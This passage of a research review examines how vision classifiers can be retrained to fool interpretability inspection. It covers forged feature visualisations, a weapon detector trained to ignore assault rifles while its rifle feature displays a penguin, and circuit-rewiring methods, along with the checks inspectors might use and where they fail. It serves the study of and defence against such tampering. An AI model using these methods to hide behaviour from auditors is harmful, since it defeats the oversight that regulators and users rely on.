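Any inspector would be suspicious of a layer in which every unit looks the same, or of the extra parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. They kept the architecture and retrained the weights so that the search for a synthetic image that strongly activates one chosen unit or feature would produce a picture of their choice. They tried to preserve the network's predictions and its internal responses to photographs.

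They used a score called AUROC to check that a unit still detected its category. For a wolf spider unit, AUROC is the probability that a random photograph of a wolf spider activates the unit more than a random photograph of something else. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

| Network | What the unit or feature detects | New synthetic image | Accuracy | AUROC |
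|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Gondola | Combine harvester | 71.9% → 71.4% | 0.99 → 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 | Wolf spider | Dalmatian with a tennis ball | 76.1% → 75.1% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| ViT-L/32, a large vision transformer | Broccoli | Sea lions on rocks | 77.0% → 76.1% | 1.00 → 0.99 |

The new images were recognisable but not exact. The spider unit's image showed the Dalmatian's eyes, its spots and the green of the ball, but did not reproduce the original composition. The CLIP similarity between this image and the target photograph rose from 0.53 to 0.69. The transformer's image matched the description "sea lions" better than "broccoli", but was no more similar to the target photograph than before.

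Bareeva and colleagues repeated the Dalmatian experiment on the first ten output units of ResNet-50 to show that they had not picked an easy case, and it worked on all ten. When they gave more weight to changing the picture, accuracy fell to 71.5% for a similarity of 0.72. Beyond that point, both accuracy and similarity got worse.

Larger networks could be altered with less loss of accuracy. An experiment changed the visualisation of a cat unit to a fish in 16 classifiers of different sizes, all trained on small images. The smallest network lost 51 percentage points of accuracy and the largest lost about 2. The owner of a modern network could probably make such a change with little loss of accuracy.

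Most of these experiments involve output units, whose meaning an inspector already knows from the class names. In a more realistic one, Bareeva and colleagues trained a weapon detector built on CLIP ViT-L/14, another large vision transformer, to classify assault rifles as harmless. They then hid the internal feature for assault rifles, which is a direction in the activations rather than a single unit. Its synthetic image changed from a rifle to a penguin. The detector still misclassified every assault rifle in the test and caught 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3%. An inspector who relied on the synthetic image would have no reason to connect this feature with weapons.

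### Misleading pictures or changed units

The main objection to these experiments is that the new images may correctly show what the altered neurons now detect. If a model's owner turns a terrier detector into a barrel detector, the neuron's top images ought to show barrels, just as a faithful explanation of the adding network had to change after the edit. Bareeva and colleagues raise this objection to Nanfack and colleagues' later work on visual circuits, in which training did not explicitly preserve the network's internal responses. The objection applies equally to the AlexNet experiments.

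The rank correlations help distinguish the two cases. A correlation of 0.53 means that 76.5% of image pairs kept their order and 23.5% flipped. After ordinary further training, only about 1.5% flipped. Replacing the top images requires far less reordering than this, since moving a few photographs to the bottom of a long list barely lowers the correlation.

| Alteration | Evidence about responses to photographs | Best description |
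|---|---|---|
| One AlexNet unit | Rank correlation −0.03 | Changed unit |
| All of conv5: the terrier unit | Rank correlation 0.07 | Changed unit |
| All of conv5: average | Rank correlation 0.53 | Substantially changed units |
| Goldfish in conv5: average | Rank correlation 0.65 | Some of both |
| Goldfish in conv5: unit 43 | Rank correlation 0.74 | Mostly a misleading picture |
| ResNet-50 layer with identical visualisations | Same prediction on all 15,878 photographs | Misleading picture |
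| ResNet-50 wolf spider unit | AUROC still 1.00 | Misleading picture |

Nanfack and colleagues interpret correlations in the middle of this range more generously. For two conv5 units with correlations of 0.575 and 0.639, they conclude that probably only a subset of images, including the original top images, changed rank. But a correlation of 0.575 means that about 21% of image pairs switched order, so such a subset would have to contain more than a tenth of the dataset.

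For the unit with the correlation of 0.639, the new images may be an improvement, because they make its response to green things easier to see. Its top images were mostly peacocks before the change and mostly green snakes and a tree frog afterward. The original top six already included a bell pepper and a tree frog, so it was probably wrong to call the unit a peacock detector even then.

Rank correlation can also exaggerate a change. It weights all swaps equally, including those between photographs that barely excite the unit, and a typical unit responds little to most photographs. A lot of reordering need not change what a unit appears to detect. In Conv1, about 16% of pairs flipped, yet the top images still showed much the same colours and textures.

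Goldfish unit 43 is AlexNet's best example of a misleading picture. Its top images changed from daisies, corn and dogs to goldfish and a wig, although about 87% of its image pairs kept their order. The pictures still accurately show what activates the unit most, but it would be a mistake to call it a goldfish detector, just as it would be to label any unit from its strongest response.

The synthetic images mislead in a different way. The altered units do respond to the artificial inputs that the search finds, but the images misrepresent how the network handles photographs, which is what an inspector wants to know.

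This conclusion is strongest for the ResNet-50 layer, because Geirhos and colleagues left the original computation in place and the added parts are inactive on photographs. The evidence for the spider unit is weaker than an AUROC of 1.00 suggests. In a more heavily altered version, the unit still scored 0.99 after the network's accuracy had fallen to 52%, so a high score does not rule out substantial damage to the network. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on the network's internal representations needs fuller analysis.

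The gender experiment seems mostly to have changed the units themselves. Besides the top images, Nanfack and colleagues compared the two groups' activations over their whole range. For each unit, they measured the largest gap, at any activation level, between the shares of the two groups' photographs that fell below that level. This gap shrank drastically, especially in the most biased units. So the 200 units did respond more similarly to the two groups, and their balanced top images described them fairly accurately. The regulator would be wrong to assume that the network must be fair because these units are. It could still get information about gender from the layer's other units, or from many small differences within the 200.

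If the pictures changed because the unit itself changed, then they don't misrepresent the unit, but that doesn't help the regulator much. The owner has still found a network that makes nearly the same decisions but looks different inside.

### Checks available to an inspector

An inspector who suspects the kind of alteration that Geirhos and colleagues made can check the architecture for extra parts, since anyone who can produce synthetic visualisations already has the weights. Bareeva and colleagues argue that extra parts are easy to spot in a standard design such as ResNet-50, but neither group measured how often inspectors would succeed. Extra parts would be harder to spot in a company's own unusual architecture, because there is no standard version for comparison.

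Tracing the connections should also work. The altered feather unit in InceptionV1 takes its input from the original feather unit, a doughnut unit and a detector of synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues note that the original units keep their true visualisations, so following the weights one step back would reveal an arrangement with no obvious purpose in a classifier. This supports the idea that examining links between units makes an interpretation more robust, at least against alterations that add new links. Examining links offers less protection against Nanfack's and Bareeva's alterations, which only adjust the values of existing weights.

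Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the photographs that activate the unit most as a defence in such cases. They compared the top 100 photographs before and after their alteration by dividing the number in both lists by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.84 for the assault rifle feature and 0.56 for the wolf spider unit, so about 91 and 72 of the 100 photographs stayed, respectively. No penguins appeared in the rifle feature's top 100. The spider unit's list contained only one Dalmatian, but it ranked first, so an inspector who checked only the top photograph would have been misled.

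The regulator can't calculate this overlap without the original network, but can check whether a unit's photographs match its synthetic image. This check would have exposed the spider unit, whose photographs showed spiders while its synthetic image showed a Dalmatian, and the AlexNet unit with goldfish photographs and a cat-like synthetic image.

A mismatch between the photographs and the synthetic image doesn't show which is accurate. The photographs were accurate for the spider unit, but the synthetic image was the better guide to the AlexNet unit's original function. Mismatches are also likely in unaltered models, since the photographs may show one thing a polysemantic unit detects and the synthetic image another. The experiments give no rate for these false alarms.

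The two pictures might also match and both be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues say that they could adapt their ResNet-50 method to change the top photographs, and that combining the two kinds of picture may therefore be unreliable. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky later tried to change both at once in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*.

Changing the visualisation settings or method did not help. In the altered ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues started the search from a photograph instead of random noise and still got nearly identical images for every unit. Bareeva and colleagues tried a different visualisation method on the altered transformer, and the image for the broccoli unit still looked more like sea lions.

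It is more promising to look at photographs from the whole range of activations, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves. Bareeva and colleagues found that their alteration sometimes changed the very top photographs substantially, but that sampling more widely near the top often recovered the original concept. The AUROC scores, which use every test photograph, identify the spider unit correctly. They also show a side effect in the weapon detector, where the rifle feature began to respond slightly to penguins (its score for them rose from 0.50 to 0.62).

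These scores require labelled photographs and a guess about what to test for. An inspector who tested for rifles would find the hidden feature, but one who tested only for penguins would learn little. Wider sampling should turn up many of the photographs that used to rank highly for the goldfish units, because most of the ordering survived, but nobody has measured how well people would do at this. Wider sampling would not have exposed the gender bias, because the alteration made the two groups' activations more alike across the whole range.

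All of these checks were tested on networks whose owners had no reason to evade them. Bareeva and colleagues' defence works partly because they trained their networks to keep the responses to photographs unchanged, and an owner who expected an inspector to look at photographs could train a network without that constraint. Geirhos and colleagues expect a cat-and-mouse game, as with adversarial examples, in which a check that catches one known alteration prompts someone to design another that evades it.

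## Experiments that alter whole circuits

When a unit's pictures are misleading, the units that feed into it may still reveal what it does. If a supposed barrel detector takes its input from units for fur, ears and snouts, an inspector has good reason to doubt the pictures. Nanfack and colleagues tested this idea in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (released in 2024, published in a journal in 2026). They altered the pictures of whole layers to see whether the circuits also changed, and then altered networks to change the circuits themselves.

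### Finding a circuit by pruning

Reading the weights of ten curve units by hand took months. Nanfack and colleagues instead used an automatic method that Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez introduced in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022). The method scores every kernel (a small grid of weights that connects one channel to another) by its effect on the circuit head, deletes all but the highest-scoring ones, and checks whether the head still responds to images as before. It doesn't retrain the remaining kernels, so any circuit it finds was already part of the network.

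In one version of the method, each weight w in a kernel gets the score

|w × ∂f/∂w|

where f is the head's activation and ∂f/∂w is how fast f changes as w changes. The score estimates how much f would change if someone set w to zero. A kernel's score is the average over its weights, added up over a large set of images.

Suppose the head is a car unit with four kernels of one weight each. When the unit is active, ∂f/∂w is the input that w multiplies, so the score is the size of that input's contribution.

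| Input | Weight | Image A | Image B | Image C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Windows | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Fur | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| **Car unit's activation** | | 8.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | |

If we keep half of the kernels, the ones for wheels and windows, the car unit's activations become 8, 3 and 4. Hamblin and colleagues compare a circuit's activations with the originals using Pearson's correlation, which is based on the values themselves rather than their order and equals 1 when the two sets of values fit a rising straight line exactly. Here it is above 0.999, so the circuit passes the check. But the circuit has lost the kernel through which fur inhibits the unit. For an image with wheels at 1, fur at 3 and nothing else, the full unit gives 0 and the circuit gives 2.

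Hamblin and colleagues ran this check on real networks with 2,000 photographs. In a version of AlexNet trained to rely on fewer kernels, all 896 units they tested kept a correlation above 0.99 when half of the relevant kernels remained. Smaller circuits varied much more. When only 0.1% of the kernels remained, about 81% of circuits no longer had an unbroken path from the image to the head.

Some units needed very few kernels. Hamblin and colleagues reduced the kernels that unit conv3:56 depended on from 12,864 to 13 while keeping its activations highly correlated with the originals. The strongest path through those 13 kernels detects a magenta dot to the right of centre. Someone who saw only the unit's synthetic visualisation might have guessed that its function was far more complex.

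The method can also separate the functions of a polysemantic unit. Unit conv5:9 responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders. Hamblin and colleagues scored the kernels once using only the terriers and once using only the cylinders. Each resulting circuit preserved the response to its own category at sizes where it had lost the response to the other. When they instead split the same images into two random halves, the two circuits were nearly the same. The unit therefore seems to contain two separate computations, and the circuit one finds depends on the images used to score the kernels.

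### Circuits after the pictures change

Nanfack and colleagues first altered both kinds of feature visualisation at once, using a method they call ProxPulse.

| Layer | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Content change in top images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, conv5 | 56.5% → 56.0% | 0.746 | 0.364 |
| AlexNet, conv4 | 56.5% → 55.7% | −0.276 | 0.282 |
| ResNet-50, an early layer | 80.3% → 79.6% | −0.377 | 0.126 |

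Most units in an altered layer ended up with the same top photographs and nearly the same synthetic image, which would probably make an inspector suspicious. ProxPulse also changed the top photographs and synthetic images in two larger networks, DenseNet-201 and ResNet-152, and lowered their accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points.

The circuits changed much less. Nanfack and colleagues drew the circuit for unit conv5:37 before and after the alteration, showing the four highest-scoring units in each layer. The head's synthetic image had completely different colours and textures afterwards, but at least half of the units shown in each earlier layer remained, and most looked much the same. In ten randomly chosen conv5 circuits, the new kernel scores correlated strongly with the old ones, and ten conv4 circuits gave a similar result.

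This supports the idea that links add robustness. In conv5, about 87% of image pairs kept their order, so the units still responded to photographs mostly as before, and it was correct that the circuits survived too.

The conv4 result is harder to interpret. A rank correlation of −0.276 means that about 64% of image pairs switched order, so these units had changed a lot. If the circuits still stayed the same, they may not have been faithful to the units. Kernel scores can hide this kind of change because they ignore the sign of a weight. In the car unit, changing the fur weight from −1 to +1 makes fur raise the activation, but the score is still 2.

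### Rebuilding the circuit at a smaller size

Nanfack and colleagues then pruned the altered conv5:37 circuit to 30% of its kernels and produced a new synthetic visualisation. The new image looked like the one from before the alteration. Pruning also weakened the alteration in unit conv4:2.

The pruning removed the kernels that produced the false image, probably because the scores come from photographs. Those kernels did little when the network processed photographs, so they got low scores.

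An inspector can run this check without the original network by visualising a unit at full size, pruning its circuit, and visualising it again. If the picture changes completely, something in the low-scoring kernels was producing the first one. Nanfack and colleagues judged the results by eye on a few circuits and did not measure how often the pictures of unaltered units change in the same way. False alarms could be common, since the ordinary visualisation of unit conv3:56 also looked more complex than that of its pruned circuit. An owner who expected the check could try to put the false image into high-scoring kernels, but nobody has tested whether that is possible.

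### Altering the circuit itself

The second method, CircuitBreaker, trains a network to push a circuit's highest-scoring kernels down the ranking while keeping the head's synthetic visualisation the same. Nanfack and colleagues used it on ten heads in each of AlexNet's conv3, conv4 and conv5, altering one circuit at a time. They judged success by four criteria:

| Criterion | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
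| The head keeps its function | Pearson correlation between activations in the pruned circuit and in an unpruned network | Similar to unaltered circuits, especially with more than half of the kernels kept |
| The network still performs well | Accuracy on ImageNet | No practical drop from 56.5% |
| The circuit changes | Rank correlation between kernel scores before and after | Weak, except in the head's own layer |
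| The pictures in the circuit change | Similarity of new synthetic images to old ones | Changed in earlier layers, but hardly at all for the head |

In the journal version, Nanfack and colleagues report that the correlation between kernel scores fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6. The preprint gives this figure for an experiment that altered 30 circuits at once, and altering one circuit at a time lowered the correlation further. A Kendall correlation of 0.6 means 80% of kernel pairs kept their order.

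The 30 circuits were all in conv4, and altering them together lowered accuracy to 55.8%. Nanfack and colleagues display two of these circuits, one of which changed somewhat and the other only slightly. Disguising most of a layer would therefore be harder for an owner than disguising a single unit. The only other network whose circuits they altered in the preprint is ResNet-50. In the diagram of that circuit, other units replaced most of those feeding into an early head.

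Two of the criteria are unclear, including the one for whether the head's function stayed the same. The captions describe a comparison with the original network, which the claim requires, but the main text could also mean a comparison with the altered network before pruning. The latter would show only that the new circuit represents the altered network well, and the head's function might still have changed.

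The picture criterion has a different problem. For each unit's new synthetic image, Nanfack and colleagues take the highest similarity to any unit's old image in the same layer and divide it by the similarity to that unit's own old image. This ratio can't be below 1, because the unit's own old image is among those compared, yet most of the values they report are below 1. The values would make sense if they had divided the other way round. Suppose a unit's new image has a similarity of 0.6 to its own old image and 0.8 to another unit's. The ratio would then be 0.75, showing that the picture changed. But it would also suggest that the two units might have swapped functions, which the measure was supposed to rule out.

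### A false explanation or a new true one

The circuit diagrams still looked plausible after the CircuitBreaker alteration. Before it, the circuit for one conv5 unit appeared to combine round outlines with a vertical axis. Afterward, the circuit contained mostly different units, but the round outlines were even more prominent. Someone who saw only the altered network would have no obvious reason to doubt its circuit.

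Whether the inspector would be wrong depends on what the training did. Training could change the car unit's kernel scores in at least two ways without changing its activation on any image.

In the first, the layer contains a spare wheel unit that always responds exactly like the original one. The owner moves the weight of 2 from the original to the spare. The original kernel's score falls from 12 to 0 and the spare's rises from 0 to 12. The circuit looks different because the network has changed, and the new explanation is true.

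In the second, the owner leaves wheels unchanged and adds weights of +10 and −10 from two sky units that always have the same activation, so their contributions cancel. If that activation is 1 in all three images, each sky kernel still scores 30, far more than wheels. A circuit that keeps the top four kernels contains both sky kernels, wheels and windows, and it passes the correlation check exactly as before. Its diagram wrongly suggests that the car unit responds mainly to sky.

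Deleting kernels would distinguish the two cases. If the network has a spare wheel unit, deleting the original wheel kernel has no effect. If it has the sky units, deleting the wheel kernel ruins the car unit, while deleting both sky kernels together does nothing. Deleting only one sky kernel would be misleading. Hamblin and colleagues warn of a related problem, that a kernel may matter in the full network but not in a pruned one, or the reverse.

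Nanfack and colleagues do not report a removal test of this kind. Their check on the head's function is a weak substitute, because the circuits they display keep 60% of the kernels. For a conv5 head in the standard AlexNet, that is more than 100,000 kernels. Many of the original top kernels could have fallen far in the ranking and stayed in the circuit. The check also covers all of these kernels, while the diagram shows only four units per layer.

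CircuitBreaker still seems more likely to produce a new true explanation than a false one. It changes the weights that the head depends on, and nothing in its training requires the old mechanism to survive. This makes Bareeva and colleagues' objection that such training may change the mechanism as well as the explanation especially strong here. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes earlier findings that further training of language models can preserve what a circuit does while changing which parts do it, which makes the old circuit out of date. Its own method uses further training to concentrate a chosen behaviour in a smaller circuit without losing general ability.

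The mechanism may also have hardly changed. One network can contain several valid circuits for the same behaviour, and a small change in the scores may make a search pick a different one. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that structural differences alone do not show that the mechanisms differ.

They recommend testing each circuit under the conditions that produced the other, and keeping only the connections that the search selected. In their language models, keeping every outgoing connection from the selected parts raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also tried their tests on six small networks known to use two different mechanisms, and the tests detected the difference. A similar test on AlexNet would run the original circuit's kernels in the altered network and the new circuit's kernels in the original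 one.

A rewired circuit would mislead someone who had approved an earlier version of the network and assumed that the old circuit still applied. It would not mislead the regulator, who has only the finished network, provided the labels on the circuit's units are right. A circuit full of kernels that cancel out would mislead both.

### Kernel scores and weights read by hand

CircuitBreaker was trained against one way of ranking kernels, so its success is weaker evidence about circuits that people work out from the weights. A kernel score reduces a grid of weights to a single number measuring how much the kernel matters. The study of curve units relied on information the score leaves out, such as whether each weight excites or inhibits and where it sits in the grid. Hamblin and colleagues' diagrams restore some of this information by colouring each connection according to the average sign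 of its weights.

Someone reading the weights by hand would probably notice the two sky kernels, since it is odd for the weights from two units with the same activation to be identical except for sign. A few units can also be checked against others in the same family. For example, if an owner rewired one of the curve units, its weights might no longer be a rotated copy of the others, and an inspector could see that without the original network.

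Rebuilding a circuit by hand is an even harder test for a misleading diagram to pass. If the diagram falsely shows that a car unit depends on sky units, a car detector built from sky units won't detect cars. But if the network has truly been rewired that way, the rebuilt circuit should pass, because the diagram is accurate.

Reading circuits by hand also has a weakness, which pruning was partly meant to fix. The published car circuit shows a few kernels and leaves out all the others that lead into the unit. Hamblin and colleagues ask what justifies that choice and how much of the unit's behaviour the simplified circuit preserves. Pruning at least allows the second question to be answered with a measurement. An owner who knew which connections people usually examine could try to hide something in the rest, and neither CircuitBreaker nor any of the other alterations tests whether that would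 work.

### Sturdier ways to find circuits

Other researchers do not appear to have repeated the CircuitBreaker experiment. Recent work on more stable circuits has mostly dealt with changes in the data. Méloux and colleagues found that resampling the data changed circuits more in larger language models, so the problem may get worse as models grow. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a scoring method for selecting circuits that vary less between samples and are about as faithful as those from a standard method.

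Anani and colleagues get their guarantee by repeating the search. For image classifiers, they run it 1,000 times, each time leaving out each image with a probability of 60%, and keep only the units selected in more than 95% of runs. At these settings, the guarantee covers a change to only one image. In a circuit for digital watches, the units this procedure dropped mostly responded to hands, wrists and other things that often appear with a watch.

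The resulting circuits are smaller and classify images better, but that doesn't make them more faithful. On one set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 recognised 7% of the objects and the certified circuits recognised 94%. A circuit that does so much better than the network can't be reproducing its behaviour. The test also uses only images of each circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled almost every image "crocodile" would do very well.

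Repeating the search would probably not help against CircuitBreaker either. The altered weights are the same in every run, so the search would keep finding the altered circuit and the method would certify it.

Interventions are more promising, because they test what the finished network uses. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) find circuits in vision transformers and switch them off. Switching off a circuit associated with violence, for example, can change how a CLIP model interprets an image of a boy with a bat. If a circuit consisted mainly of kernels that cancel each other out, switching it off should have much less effect than its scores suggest.

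Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) go further in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* and prove that a circuit stays faithful over a continuous range of inputs. Such a proof would also apply to an altered network, since it concerns the weights the inspector has. But Anani and colleagues point out that the method needs exact verification, which so far limits it to small networks and simple images such as handwritten digits and traffic signs.

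## Measurements and human tests on unaltered networks

Most networks haven't been altered to mislead an inspector, but their feature visualisations might still be misleading. The theorems about a unit's strongest response show that the pictures can fail, but not how often they do. To investigate, researchers have measured how a network processes its own visualisations and tested whether people who see the pictures can predict what a unit will respond to.

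### How a network processes its own visualisations

Geirhos and colleagues made a feather unit look like a doughnut unit by sending photographs and synthetic images along different paths through the network. They then asked whether an ordinary InceptionV1 also processes the two kinds of image differently. To explain how the network recognises cats in photographs, a synthetic image of a cat should activate many of the same intermediate units as the photographs do.

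They tested output units, because the class names show what those units are meant to detect. In each layer, they used Spearman's correlation to compare the activations that two images produced. They did this for photographs of the same class, for photographs of different classes, and for photographs paired with synthetic visualisations of their class. They then put the results on a common scale:

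path similarity = (v − d) / (s − d)

Here v is the average correlation between a class's photographs and its visualisations, s is the average for photographs of the same class, and d is the average for photographs of different classes. If s is 0.30, d is 0.10 and v is 0.15, the path similarity is 0.25. A score of 1 means that the network processes the visualisation like another photograph of the class, and a score of 0 means that it processes the visualisation like a photograph of a different class. Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers sampled ten classes, with ten visualisations for each.

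The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network's layers. In many of these layers, photographs of cats had no more in common with visualisations of cats than with photographs of pizza. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The low scores in early layers are not very worrying, because a synthetic image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. The scores in the middle layers matter more, because researchers describe many of the units there as detectors of object parts, and a good picture of a cat should contain the parts of a cat. The rise in the late layers is expected whether or not the picture is good, because the search adjusts the image until it strongly activates the output unit, and that activation comes through the layers just before it. Geirhos and colleagues also point out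 that similar activations in late layers don't show that the network processed the two images along the same path.

They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports. The check covers only the output units of one network and one way of making synthetic images, so it doesn't test pictures of hidden units such as the curve detectors. It also compares whole layers, the largest of which has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position. A synthetic image that repeats a cat's eye across the picture may score low partly because the activations are in the wrong places. Two images could also share the few units that matter most for recognising a cat while differing in thousands of others. Still, anyone who uses these pictures to explain how the network handles photographs now has to show that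 the difference in activations doesn't undermine the explanation.

### Unusual images, and what a pass would prove

Synthetic visualisations look unlike any photograph, so a reviewer asked whether they failed the check only because they were unusual inputs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are about 10% to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only photographs of things that are not in any ImageNet class.

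Except in the last few layers, activations for two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing were much more similar than activations for an ImageNet photograph and a visualisation of its class. The same was true of ImageNet-V2. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, because if unusual images were generally processed unpredictably, the NINCO photographs should also have produced dissimilar activations.

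Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic visualisations may be far more unusual than anything in NINCO. That could explain why the visualisations fail, but it wouldn't make them more useful. If an image is so unlike a photograph that the network processes it differently, it is a poor guide to how the network processes photographs.

Passing the check would not prove that a visualisation is reliable either. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds to the grass but ignores the cow. A synthetic image of a realistic cow on grass would produce much the same activations as the photographs and get a high score. Someone who saw it would probably call the unit a cow detector. Top-activating photographs can mislead in the same way, even though they pass the check almost by definition because they are photographs.

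### Choosing between two photographs

The path check doesn't involve people, and a picture that the network processes strangely might still help someone understand a unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two photographs and had to choose the one that activated a unit very strongly, while the other activated it very weakly. To help them choose, they also saw reference images that activated the unit strongly or weakly, which were either synthetic visualisations or photographs from ImageNet.

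Guessing gives 50%, and participants who saw no reference images scored close to that. The others did much better:

| Participants | Reference images | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| 23 | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| 23 | One strongest | 64% | 73% |

So synthetic images carry information about a unit. But photographs worked better, which surprised the researchers, who had included them only as a simple baseline. Participants who saw photographs were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. When the researchers repeated the experiment, photographs kept their advantage, but the score for synthetic images fell by ten percentage points, so the 82% is less reliable than the 92%.

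Neither participants' inexperience nor the choice of units explained the synthetic images' poor results. People who knew about image networks or feature visualisation did no better than people who didn't. Units that the researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the participants also had to choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want to explain how networks respond to natural images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the path check may explain the gap, since the network processes synthetic images differently from the photographs in the question.

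The task is also easier than understanding a unit. The correct photograph comes from the same end of the ranking as the strongest reference images, so a participant can succeed by noticing that they look alike. For example, the late and early fur units respond very differently to a moderate amount of fur, but the right answer for both is the furrier photograph, so someone could score 100% on both without knowing that the units differ. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and that they did not know how the participants had done it.

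### Covering part of a photograph

Synthetic visualisations are supposed to separate what causes a unit to fire from what usually accompanies the cause. Photographs that activate a dog unit will show both eyes and faces, while a synthetic image might show only eyes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could use this information.

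Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1. One copy had a square patch placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other had the patch where it reduced the activation least. They had to choose the copy that still activated the unit strongly. Someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

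The experiment involved 323 people recruited online, and two of the researchers also took the test as experts. Each online participant saw one kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs with one clear patch, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images | 66% to 67% |

People scored 60% without reference images, probably because they could guess from the photograph itself. For example, a patch over a dog's head is likely to matter more than one over the sky. Synthetic images raised the score by only seven points, to about the same level as photographs did, and the experts' results followed the same pattern. Even if synthetic images isolate causes, they didn't help people more than photographs did here.

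In the blurred photographs, the researchers left clear only the patch that mattered most to the unit. This showed participants the cause directly, but the blurred photographs worked no better than ordinary ones. So part of the difficulty may lie in the task, or in units that don't respond to anything people can easily recognise. The experiment gives no reason to prefer synthetic images to photographs, but it is weaker evidence that synthetic images contain no causal information.

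### Larger networks and harder questions

Networks larger than InceptionV1 might have clearer units, because they don't need to store as many features in each one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks using the task in which people choose between two photographs. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 responses passed quality checks.

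With photographs as reference images, people scored about 80% on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in all seven networks where the researchers tested them. The researchers left two vision transformers out of this test because they knew of no sound way to make synthetic images for them. Synthetic images were clearly better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped much more.

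*Capability ≠ Interpretability* reached a similar conclusion about newer models.

This 2026 study of six vision models found no relation between a model's task performance and how interpretable it is to people. Models tended to be more interpretable when the way they grouped images more closely matched people's broad categories. Matching people's judgements of fine visual detail mattered less.

The 2023 experiment also included harder questions. In the standard version, the two photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's ranking. For two networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel replaced them with slightly less extreme ones, taking the strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile, which is about 12,800th among ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs. Accuracy with photographs as references dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost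 to 50%. Units that were easy in the standard version were not reliably easy in the harder one.

This is probably the most important result for anyone who labels units from pictures. Oikarinen and Weng found that in ResNet-50, the top 1% of photographs account for only a small part of what a typical unit does. People's understanding was already failing at the edge of that group.

The question might be unfair if the photographs that activate a unit most strongly formed a separate group with different content. The researchers looked at the activations of 15 InceptionV1 units and found that they tapered off smoothly, with no second peak at the top. This makes a separate group less likely, but the content could still change gradually, as it does for the unit that responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dog-like animals. For someone trying to label the unit, though, such a change would be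 a problem with the pictures rather than the question.

Participants also rated their confidence. Confident answers were more often correct in almost every network when the references were photographs, but in at most two networks when they were synthetic images. People were wrong more often with synthetic images, and they were also bad at telling when they were wrong.

### Scoring units without people

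Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, so researchers have tried to predict how people would score in these experiments.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaced the participant with a program that measures how similar two images look. The program's results agreed with people's judgments of which units were predictable in the early layers of a ResNet-50. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, which needs no human ratings and correlates well with existing ones. According to Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, an online companion to the paper, the score also reproduces the ranking of networks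 from the 2023 experiment. A workshop version of the paper reports a new experiment with people that confirmed the score's predictions.

A score like this can show which of a network's thousands of units people are likely to find clear, which would help an inspector decide where to look. But it has the same weakness as the task it imitates, so the late and early fur units should both score highly. The 2024 paper also opens by noting that people can optimise whatever they can measure at scale. The hope is to build more interpretable networks this way, but an owner could also train a network to have clear pictures without making them more accurate.

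### Showing a range of images

A method from May 2026 tries to fix the pictures themselves. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation should show how a unit's activity changes the mix of natural images one would expect to see, instead of showing only the images at the extreme. Their method, EnergyDPS, draws images from the distribution

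q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β s(x))

Here p(x) is how common image x is among natural images, s(x) is the activation it produces, and β sets how strongly the distribution favours high activations. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to that of natural images, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

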